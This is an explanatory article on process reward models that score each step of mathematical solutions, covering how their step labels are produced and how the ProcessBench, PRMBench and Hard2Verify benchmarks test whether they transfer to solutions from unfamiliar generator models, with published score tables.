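# How well process reward models judge other models' reasoning: evidence from step-level error benchmarks

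## What a process reward model learns and what transfer means

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out a chain of intermediate steps and then an answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model trained to score each of those steps for correctness. The main alternative, an outcome reward model, gives one score to the whole solution. Step scores show where a solution goes wrong, and researchers use them mostly to choose the best of several candidate solutions and to supply rewards when they train a model by reinforcement learning.

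The language model that wrote the solution is called the generator, or in many papers the policy model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used the same fixed generator to write both the solutions their PRM learned from and those it later ranked. In practice, people usually train a PRM on solutions from one or two generators and then use it to score solutions from whatever model they are using, which may be newer, larger or from another company. The PRM's scores may be less accurate on that model's solutions.

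### Steps and scores

A PRM can score steps only after someone has decided where each step ends. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to put every step on its own line. Qwen, the language-model team at Alibaba, recommends splitting its own mathematics models' solutions at blank lines. Both rules are conventions, and generators differ in how well their output fits them. Some use so many blank lines that a solution splits into fragments, while others put several inferences in one long paragraph.

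The model then gives each step a score between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the score of step t as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1 … s_t)), where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the network, and σ maps any real number into the range from 0 to 1. The score depends only on that step and the ones before it. In Qwen's released PRMs, a special marker follows each step, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "positive" at that marker, so one pass over the solution produces all the scores.

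Developers almost always build a PRM from an existing language model, called the base model, which may or may not be the model that generated the training solutions. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of the base model that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a score. They then fine-tuned it on labeled steps, with y = 1 for a good step and y = 0 for a bad one, minimising −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], a penalty that grows as the score r moves away from y. The PRM therefore learns to predict the label a step would have received, so if the labels measure something slightly different from correctness, the PRM's scores do too.

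Some newer PRMs write a short critique of each step before scoring it. A critic model, by contrast, is a general language model prompted to find errors, with no special training as a PRM.

### From scores to a first error

A step counts as wrong if its score falls below a chosen decision threshold. In an invented problem, Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each, pays with a 20-dollar note and gives half of her change to her brother. How much does she keep? A generator writes four steps, and a PRM gives them the following scores, which are also invented.

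| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 0.96 |
| 2 | The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars. | 0.62 |
| 3 | Half of the change is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 dollars. | 0.21 |
| 4 | Ana keeps 10 dollars. | 0.35 |

Step 3 is the first error because it halves the note but not the change. With a threshold of 0.5, steps 3 and 4 score below the threshold, so step 3 is correctly predicted as the first error. With a threshold of 0.7, step 2 is wrongly predicted as the first error. With a threshold of 0.2, no step scores below the threshold, so the solution is wrongly predicted to have no error.

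The first-error task is to give the position of the earliest wrong step in a solution, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for it, built from 3,400 solutions that human experts had checked. The benchmark covers only the first error because later steps are hard to grade. Step 4 above, for example, follows from step 3, but reasonable people would disagree about whether it is wrong.

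In one *ProcessBench* problem, neighbours put out 18 pink lawn flamingos, take back a third, paint those white and return them, then add 18 more pink ones. The solution goes wrong in its second step, which counts the six repainted birds as both pink and white, and the two remaining steps carry the miscount forward without adding a new error. According to EvalScope's *ProcessBench* documentation, the correct answer is 1, which means the second step because counting starts from 0. Qwen tested two of its PRMs on this solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the four steps 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0, while an earlier PRM trained only on human labels scored them 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94. At a threshold of 0.5, both models flag only the second step. At 0.2, only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would flag it.

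### Three sources of step labels

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central difficulty in building PRMs is getting reliable step labels without paying people to check everything. Three methods produce most of the training data.

The oldest way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had labellers read solutions to competition problems from MATH and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no model solution to compare against, and for about 95% of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM scored highly, because labels on those would teach it the most.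 Only about 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer. The dataset has roughly 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and a single generator built on GPT-4 wrote all of the solutions. The Qwen team counted neutral labels as positive when it trained on the dataset.

Monte Carlo labelling scores each step of a solution by sampling completions instead of having a person read it. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate this, another model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from the end of that step, and each final answer is compared with the known one. The soft label is the share of answers that match, and the hard label is 1 if any match and 0 otherwise. If two of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues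 sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several small models, used the mathematics model LLemma-7B as the completer with N = 8, and trained on the hard labels. They obtained about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 for MATH. The method needs a known final answer for every problem and a lot of computing, since each step takes eight completions.

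A Monte Carlo label describes what the completer can do after the step. In the pens example, a completer that notices the slip in step 3 and goes back to the 8 dollars will reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a hard label of 1. Zhang and colleagues say that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas Monte Carlo estimates a value, the chance of future success.

For judge labels, a general language model checks the solution, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the problem and the solution in numbered paragraphs, and told it to analyse each paragraph in turn, stop at the first one containing an error, and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The paragraph where the analysis stops is labelled as the first error. The prompt contains no reference answer, so the label's accuracy depends on the judge's own mathematical ability.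 Most pipelines also prompt for a verdict and convert the text into a label, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains on the judge's probabilities directly. Experiments are needed to show which of the three labelling methods produces the PRM that works best on unfamiliar solutions.

### Balanced F1

A benchmark for the first-error task contains both flawed and correct solutions, and a PRM can do well on one kind by neglecting the other. ProcessBench therefore reports an accuracy for each. On flawed solutions, a prediction is correct only if it names the first wrong step, with no credit for an adjacent step. On correct solutions, the PRM must flag no step. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies a and b, 2ab / (a + b). Zheng and colleagues call it F1, but it is not the usual F1 of precision and recall, so balanced F1 is a clearer name.

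On OlympiadBench, the part of ProcessBench with olympiad-level problems, the PRM that Qwen trained on PRM800K located the error in 35.7% of flawed solutions and passed 87.3% of correct ones. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, 2 × 35.7 × 87.3 / (35.7 + 87.3) = 50.7. The ordinary average would be 61.5, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, which here is the rate of finding errors.

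A PRM that always answered "no error" would score 100% on correct solutions and 0% on flawed ones. An ordinary average would give it 50, the same as some serious attempts. The harmonic mean, or balanced F1, would give it 0 because its numerator is the product of the two scores. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct came close to this as a critic on the hardest problems in ProcessBench. It passed 98.3% of correct solutions and located 0.9% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem on the same set. It found the error in 32.0% of flawed solutions but passed only 0.8% of the correct ones, for a balanced F1 of 1.6.

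The threshold directly affects this number. Several of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested output a yes or no for each step, but two from the company Skywork output raw scores. For those two, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best balanced F1 on the GSM8K problems and used it for the whole benchmark. When they instead chose the best threshold for each part of the benchmark, Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1. Nearly all of the gain came from correct solutions, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.1%. A PRM can therefore score lower on new material just because its threshold no longer fits. But the threshold explains only a small part of the low score here, since 27.1 is still poor even though the researchers tuned the threshold on the test data.

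PRMBench, the other main benchmark, uses a different scale from ProcessBench, so a score of 50 on one is not equivalent to a 50 on the other. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, label every step of a solution, not just the first bad one, and report their own measure, PRMScore. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes PRMScore as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for erroneous reasoning and one for correct reasoning. Under a plain average, a PRM that scores zero on one of these still receives half of its score on the other.

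### What can change between training and test

When a PRM meets solutions unlike its training data, at least five things may have changed.

- The generator. Models from one developer's line, such as Qwen or Llama, form a model family and share training data and style, so moving between two Qwen models is probably a smaller change than moving from Qwen to Llama.
- The base model. Two PRMs with identical training labels can still differ because one started from a model that was better at mathematics.
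- The completer or judge. The same wrong step can get a 0 from a weak completer and a 1 from a strong one that recovers from it.
- The difficulty of the problems.
- The format of the steps. ProcessBench solutions do not keep the line breaks their generators gave them. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct re-split them all, because the original steps varied so much in length.

Below, "transfer" means only the first of these, how well a PRM judges solutions by generators whose work it was not trained on. Most experiments do not isolate it. The table lists two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues compared and the benchmark they used. Both PRMs have seven billion parameters (the "7B" in the name of their base model).

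| | PRM trained on PRM800K | PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | one GPT-4-based model | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | twelve Qwen and Llama models |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | does not apply |
| Labels | human | eight completions by Qwen2.5-Math models | human |
| Problems | MATH | about 500,000 with known answers | grade-school to olympiad |
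| Steps | one per line | split at blank lines | re-split by a Qwen model |

The two PRMs share a base model, which makes them easier to compare, but everything else differs. The second PRM has an advantage on transfer because two of the twelve models that wrote the test solutions, the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, also wrote some of its training solutions. None of the twelve wrote any of the first PRM's training solutions. If one PRM beats the other, any of the four differences in the table could be the reason, and the result alone doesn't show which.

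The effect of harder problems is especially easy to mistake for poor transfer to new generators. The PRM trained on PRM800K gets a balanced F1 of 62.6 on the MATH part of ProcessBench and 50.7 on OlympiadBench. It never saw any of the generators in either part during training, so unfamiliar generators alone cannot explain the twelve-point drop. Harder problems are the more likely cause, although the mix of generators also differs a little between the two parts.

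Generalisation to new problems is also sometimes mistaken for transfer to new generators. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, and described this as out-of-distribution generalisation. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 sampled solutions (best-of-N) gave the right answer on 72.9% of the questions, against 61.3% for a majority vote among the samples. Because the solutions came from the same generator the PRM had trained on, the result is good evidence that it generalises to new problems but doesn't test whether it can judge other models' solutions.

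The worry that a PRM may misjudge solutions written by other models comes mostly from an argument that Zheng and colleagues made when PRMs did badly in their first ProcessBench results. They argued that Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on the model that generated the solutions, and so "would naturally fail" to indicate whether another model's steps are correct. They presented this as an intuition. The PRMs they compared differed in base model, training problems and label source as well as generator, so the scores are consistent with the argument but are not a test of it. A direct test would change only the generator and keep the base model, labelling method, problems and step format the same.

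## Who wrote the solutions in the benchmarks, and who marked the errors

A benchmark is good evidence of how well a PRM transfers to other models only if its solutions come from models whose output the PRM didn't train on and contain the mistakes those models actually make. The three benchmarks differ on both points. ProcessBench and PRMBench are still the usual step-level tests, and *GPRM*, a November 2026 paper proposing a new PRM, uses both. Hard2Verify is newer and much smaller, and its solutions come from stronger models.

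### ProcessBench: natural errors by twelve models

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which have olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Four were Llama models from Meta with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and eight were Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion, two of them specialised for mathematics.

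The set of models that wrote the solutions differs between parts. The team left four less accurate models out of the two olympiad-level parts, and a bug in their code lost the MATH solutions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. GSM8K therefore has solutions from twelve models, MATH from ten, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH from eight each, only two of them Llama models. When a PRM's score falls from one part to the next, the set of models may have changed as well as the difficulty.

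The team then sampled solutions by final answer, taking 200 correct and 200 incorrect for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other parts, and tried not to draw too heavily on the weakest or strongest models. This procedure does not ensure that every generator has the same problems, so a gap between two generators' scores may come partly from the problems. Each item is labeled with its generator, so results can be broken down by generator, although some generators have far more items than others.

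Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution, after passing an exam and a tutorial. Errors included wrong calculations or formulas, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Because the experts hesitated over problems they were unsure how to solve, the team also gave them the reference solutions, but told them to still check every step.

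Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team threw the solution out. The team discarded about 30% of solutions overall, so the 3,400 that remained came from roughly 4,900. It also dropped solutions with a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find, which made up less than 1%.

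ProcessBench is probably easier than a random sample of solutions would be, because it discarded the solutions that experts found hardest to agree on. The experts often disagreed even on the solutions that were kept. The first three agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. For the other 52.2%, at least one expert named a different step or found no error. A PRM that misses the label on one of these may match a mathematician's judgement. The discards also mean that subtle or arguable errors are probably under-represented. If one generator makes more of those errors than another, ProcessBench will make the two look more alike than they are.

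The experts also found errors in many solutions with the right answer.

| Part | Right-answer solutions | Of these, with an error | Share | Flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 47.8% |

Of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, 521 contain an error. The share with errors rose with problem difficulty for every generator, and no generator stood out. These errors are a problem for Monte Carlo labels, which depend only on final answers. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, a right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound, so a PRM trained on such labels may learn to approve faulty steps.

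### What re-splitting removes and what it leaves

Zheng and colleagues re-split all the solutions into steps before the experts saw them. They replaced every line break with a space, then told Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert blank lines between steps without changing the content. The model changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team removed the solutions whose final answer had changed.

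The published example is a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct to a problem about the foci of an ellipse. Re-splitting moved the breaks but kept the wording, the order of the argument and the answer, (10, 3). The re-splitting model also changed the formula delimiters from dollar signs to backslashes with brackets, so some of the generator's original formatting was lost.

Re-splitting removes differences in step length, so a PRM cannot lose points on ProcessBench because a generator writes in long blocks or fragments. Generators still differ in vocabulary, choice of method, how much they explain and the kinds of mistakes they make. ProcessBench therefore tests whether a PRM can follow another model's reasoning after it has been re-split into steps. People who use PRMs often split the raw output at line breaks instead, so accuracy in practice may well be lower than on the benchmark.

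In their 2025 survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues, a different group from the ProcessBench team, argue that splitting solutions at fixed markers can lead a PRM to penalise valid partial steps just because the cut fell at an awkward place. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a paper on PRMs for long solutions, similarly reports that splitting at blank lines breaks up connected thoughts and produces a very large number of steps. The paper uses the ProcessBench method to re-split long solutions, then trains a generator on the result to mark sensible steps itself.

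Re-splitting the solutions may have had a side effect, because a Qwen model chose the step boundaries in all of them, including the Llama ones. Many PRMs start from Qwen base models, so those boundaries might suit them better. The ProcessBench results can't show how much this helps them, since the benchmark tested every PRM on the re-split text.

### PRMBench: one generator's solutions, edited

Song and colleagues made PRMBench mostly by editing existing solutions. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, all written by its single GPT-4-based generator, and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each one to contain a chosen type of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. Its solutions average 13.4 steps, about two of which are faulty, compared with an average of 7.1 steps in ProcessBench.

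| Category | What the PRM should notice | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Steps that add nothing | 758 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 |
| Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts | 757 |
| Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step | 758 |
| Domain consistency | A rule applied where it does not hold | 757 |
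| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence | 757 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 756 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that still looks right | 750 |
| Multi-solution consistency | No fault: different correct solutions to one problem | 165 |

Redundant and circular steps do not make a solution wrong, so about a quarter of the items test for flaws that a PRM trained only on correctness has not been trained to detect. The evaluation collects separate redundancy and validity scores for each step.

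The 165 multi-solution items are the only ones in which another model wrote the whole solution. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen, wrote these solutions, and the team filtered out the incorrect ones. Because these items contain no errors, they can test whether a PRM wrongly flags another model's correct work, but not whether it finds that model's mistakes.

PRMScore is w₁ × F1neg + w₂ × F1, where F1neg is the F1 score for faulty steps and F1 is the one for correct steps. Song and colleagues designed the weights to separate the models as much as possible, but their published totals match a plain average of the two F1 scores. For example, Skywork-PRM-1.5B has an F1 of 88.6 on correct steps and 33.6 on faulty ones, and its PRMScore is 61.1.

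About 84% of the steps in PRMBench are correct, so a PRM that approved every step would have an F1 of roughly 91 on correct steps and 0 on faulty ones. Its PRMScore would be about 46. The same PRM would have a balanced F1 of 0 on ProcessBench.

Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, checked a tenth of the items. They judged whether each edited solution was plausible and wrong in the intended way, and whether it really differed from the original. More than 92% of items passed the first check and more than 98% passed the second. If the unchecked items are similar, as many as 500 of the 6,216 may have an unsuitable edit. In a separate test, three volunteers labelled 450 items themselves and reached a PRMScore of 83.8, so even people disagreed with the benchmark's labels fairly often.

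### Inserted errors and natural errors

Inserted errors can look odd, as in an example that Song and colleagues publish. The problem is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines, then spends several steps on an irrelevant formula for a sum of sines before giving the right value, 1/8. The last step reads, "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x," which a generator seems very unlikely to write at the end of an ordinary solution. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as faulty, including the one with the right value, and the last step as correct.

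Zheng and colleagues give an example of a natural error from ProcessBench. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then used the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the right-hand side has the opposite sign. This led to cos 28°, but the correct n is 152. The surrounding text is fluent and contains no sign of the error, so a PRM can catch it only by checking the identity.

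Even if all of GPT-4o's edits were that subtle, PRMBench would provide little evidence about transfer, because nearly every item is text from one GPT-4-based generator that GPT-4o then changed. The researchers also chose to include about 750 errors of each type, whereas a real generator might make many calculation slips and almost no circular arguments.

The first error in a PRMBench solution also tends to come later, at step 7.8 on average, while many first errors in ProcessBench come within the first few steps. Song and colleagues drew on both the training and test sets of PRM800K for PRMBench, so a PRM trained on that dataset may have already been trained on the correct solution that an item was based on.

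*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes injected errors because they may not represent the ones models make naturally. The paper doesn't test this, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes software bug detectors that scored above 90% accuracy on artificial bugs. On real code repositories, fewer than 10% of the bugs they reported were real. The paper attributes this gap to the mismatch between artificial and real bugs, though some of the drop would happen without it, because real bugs are rare and false alarms easily outnumber them. Adding a second phase of training on real bugs improved the detectors.

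However, inserted errors are not always easier to spot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into code that a model had written, and compared these with bugs that human raters had found in model answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. The comparison is biased towards finding inserted bugs harder to catch, because the natural set contained only bugs that someone had already noticed.

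*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) is about training the generator, not a judge. Models trained to recognise and correct inserted errors in toy tasks such as Sudoku did not match the performance of online reinforcement learning, even with perfect solutions and verifiers. Together, these studies are a good reason not to read a PRMBench score as an estimate of how well a PRM will find an unfamiliar model's mistakes. PRMBench is more useful for identifying which types of fault a PRM overlooks.

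*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method with a different generator. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, fine-tuned for the task, wrote solutions in which each step follows one of six reasoning patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts or verifying a result. GPT-4o then inserted errors of 20 types, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the results and accepted 92.7% of them, leaving 2,995 items. On a tenth of the data, Gemini's verdicts agreed with those of three human volunteers 93.3% of the time. Because GPT-4o wrote the errors in both benchmarks, good scores on both are weaker evidence of a PRM's ability than good scores on two independent tests would be.

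### Hard2Verify: natural errors by much stronger models

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce collected 80 problems from ten recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, some of the strongest models of 2025, each wrote one solution to every problem. The researchers then removed solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps or had broken output, which left 200 of the 240.

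About 78.5% of the items are open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. Many of the open-ended items ask for a proof, so they often have no final answer that Monte Carlo labelling could use.

The prompt told the generators to write an exam-style proof and to mark where each step begins and ends. Step length therefore varies with the generator, and a PRM has to handle steps of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps.

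The annotation took more than 500 hours. A company called Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of grading, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. The use of language models is a small weakness, since an annotator who relied on one could have missed some of the same errors it missed.

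The annotators labeled all 1,860 steps, 1,080 as correct and 780 as incorrect. The labeling rules are stricter than those of ProcessBench. Annotators mark a step wrong if it applies a theorem without meeting its conditions, and they mark a proof's conclusion wrong if the proof misses a case. In one solution to an olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong, but a fairly strong open model acting as a critic judged it correct.

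Hard2Verify and ProcessBench differ most in how they treat the steps after a mistake. Under Hard2Verify's rule, a step that rests on an earlier error counts as wrong, even if its own calculation is right. For example, its instructions say that if a solution claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. In the pens problem from the previous section, step 4 ("Ana keeps 10 dollars") would be wrong under this rule, while ProcessBench would not grade it.

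PRMBench does not follow the strict rule. In its step-consistency items, solutions average 14.2 steps and the first fault comes on average at step 9.1, but only 1.6 steps per solution are labeled faulty.

The labelling rule can greatly change a PRM's benchmark score. In the flamingo problem, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the two steps after the miscount 0.98 and 1.0. These scores don't count against it on ProcessBench, but both would be mistakes under Hard2Verify's rule. A PRM trained on labels that stop at the first error, as most PRM800K labels do, has had little training on the stricter rule. A low step-level score on Hard2Verify may therefore come from the labelling rule and not from the unfamiliar generators.

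Pandit and colleagues also report results on finding the first error, as in ProcessBench, and on judging whole solutions. Both tasks are less exposed to this problem. Pandit and colleagues use balanced F1 for all three tasks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels but reports precision and recall on the faulty steps, so its figures are not directly comparable with balanced F1.

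The benchmark's small size is a more serious limit. Pandit and colleagues' reported accuracies imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct, so passing one more of them raises a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions by 2.4 percentage points. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are fully correct, far too few to measure how often a verifier wrongly rejects its correct work. The team also tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 randomly chosen solutions. The PRMs' reported accuracies are consistent with testing on the other 100, of which about 18 are fully correct.

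Hard2Verify has an advantage over ProcessBench for studying transfer because its three generators all worked on the same 80 problems. Comparisons between them therefore use the same problems, except where solutions were removed. None of the three belongs to the Qwen or Llama families, which supply the base models or training solutions for many open PRMs.

Comparing a PRM's scores on Hard2Verify and ProcessBench is much less informative about transfer, because the problems, the length of the arguments and the standard of proof all differ. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of natural errors in scientific and logical reasoning, draws on a wider range of generators than earlier benchmarks, but comparing scores on it with scores on ProcessBench would have the same difficulty because the subject matter also differs.

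The table compares the construction of the three main benchmarks.

| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 6,216 solutions | 200 solutions |
| Generators | 12 open models | One GPT-4-based model, edited by GPT-4o; QwQ-32B-Preview for 165 items | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Families | Qwen, Llama | GPT, with a few Qwen items | GPT, Gemini, Claude |
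| Origin of errors | Natural | Inserted by GPT-4o | Natural |
| Step breaks | Re-split by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | From PRM800K, altered by the edits | Marked by the generator |
| Annotators | Three to five experts per solution | GPT-4o's edits, with five volunteers checking 10% | 52 annotators, four rounds |
| Labelled unit | First wrong step, or none | Every step | Every step, with steps that rest on an error counted as wrong |

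## What published process reward models score on solutions they were not trained on

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the base models of the best-known open PRMs and the models that generated their training solutions. The table adds label sources from Zheng and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues to this list. The last two rows are PRMs that the Qwen team trained for comparison.

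| PRM | Base model | Generator of the training solutions | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B tuned on MetaMath | Monte Carlo |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B tuned on MetaMath | Monte Carlo |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Monte Carlo |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, same sizes | Llama-2 tuned on mathematics, and Qwen2-Math models | Unclear |
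| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, same sizes | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | Monte Carlo and judge, with consensus filtering |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | One GPT-4-based model | Human |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Same data as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo |

RLHFlow is an open-source project for training reward models. The "Mistral" and "Deepseek" in its PRMs' names refer to the models that generated the training solutions, and both PRMs use a Llama as their base model. MetaMath is a set of synthetic mathematics questions. The Math-Shepherd entry may be simplified, since Wang and colleagues describe using several small models to write their training solutions.

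Of the PRMs covered here, only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B were trained on solutions from models that also wrote ProcessBench solutions. Those models, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B and 72B, wrote 768 of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions (23%). None of the other PRMs were trained on solutions from a ProcessBench generator, but Skywork was trained partly on solutions by Qwen2-Math models, which belong to the same family as the Qwen models that wrote 69% of the benchmark.

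### Scores on ProcessBench

The table gives balanced F1 on each part of ProcessBench. The average weights the four parts equally, although the GSM8K part is much smaller than the others.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
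| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
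| *Critic:* Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| *Critic:* GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| *Critic:* QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| *Critic:* o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

When Zheng and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, the best PRM they had not trained themselves was Skywork-PRM-7B, which averaged 42.1. Several general language models scored much higher with only a prompt, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9. Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

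This fairly described the PRMs available in 2024, but it soon went out of date. Zhang and colleagues released two PRMs in 2025, and both beat every critic in the table except o1-mini. Their scores also fall the least on harder problems. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, the 72B model's score drops 16 points, compared with 50 for Skywork-PRM-7B and 55 for the Qwen-based PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data.

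### Missing errors and rejecting correct work

A low balanced F1 does not show whether a PRM fails to locate errors, rejects correct solutions, or both. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions that it passed.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
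|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 / 82.9 | 43.8 / 69.2 | 17.9 / 31.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 33.8 / 99.0 | 21.7 / 72.2 | 8.2 / 43.1 | 9.6 / 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 / 97.9 | 74.2 / 88.2 | 67.9 / 82.0 | 64.8 / 78.8 |

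Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd misses more errors as the problems get harder. On Omni-MATH it passes 95% of the correct solutions but finds only 4% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues found that it located just 1.2% of the errors in the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. This is not surprising, because Monte Carlo labels often mark such errors as good steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located 64.5% of the errors in the same solutions, almost exactly its rate on all flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so a right answer did not make errors harder for it to locate there.

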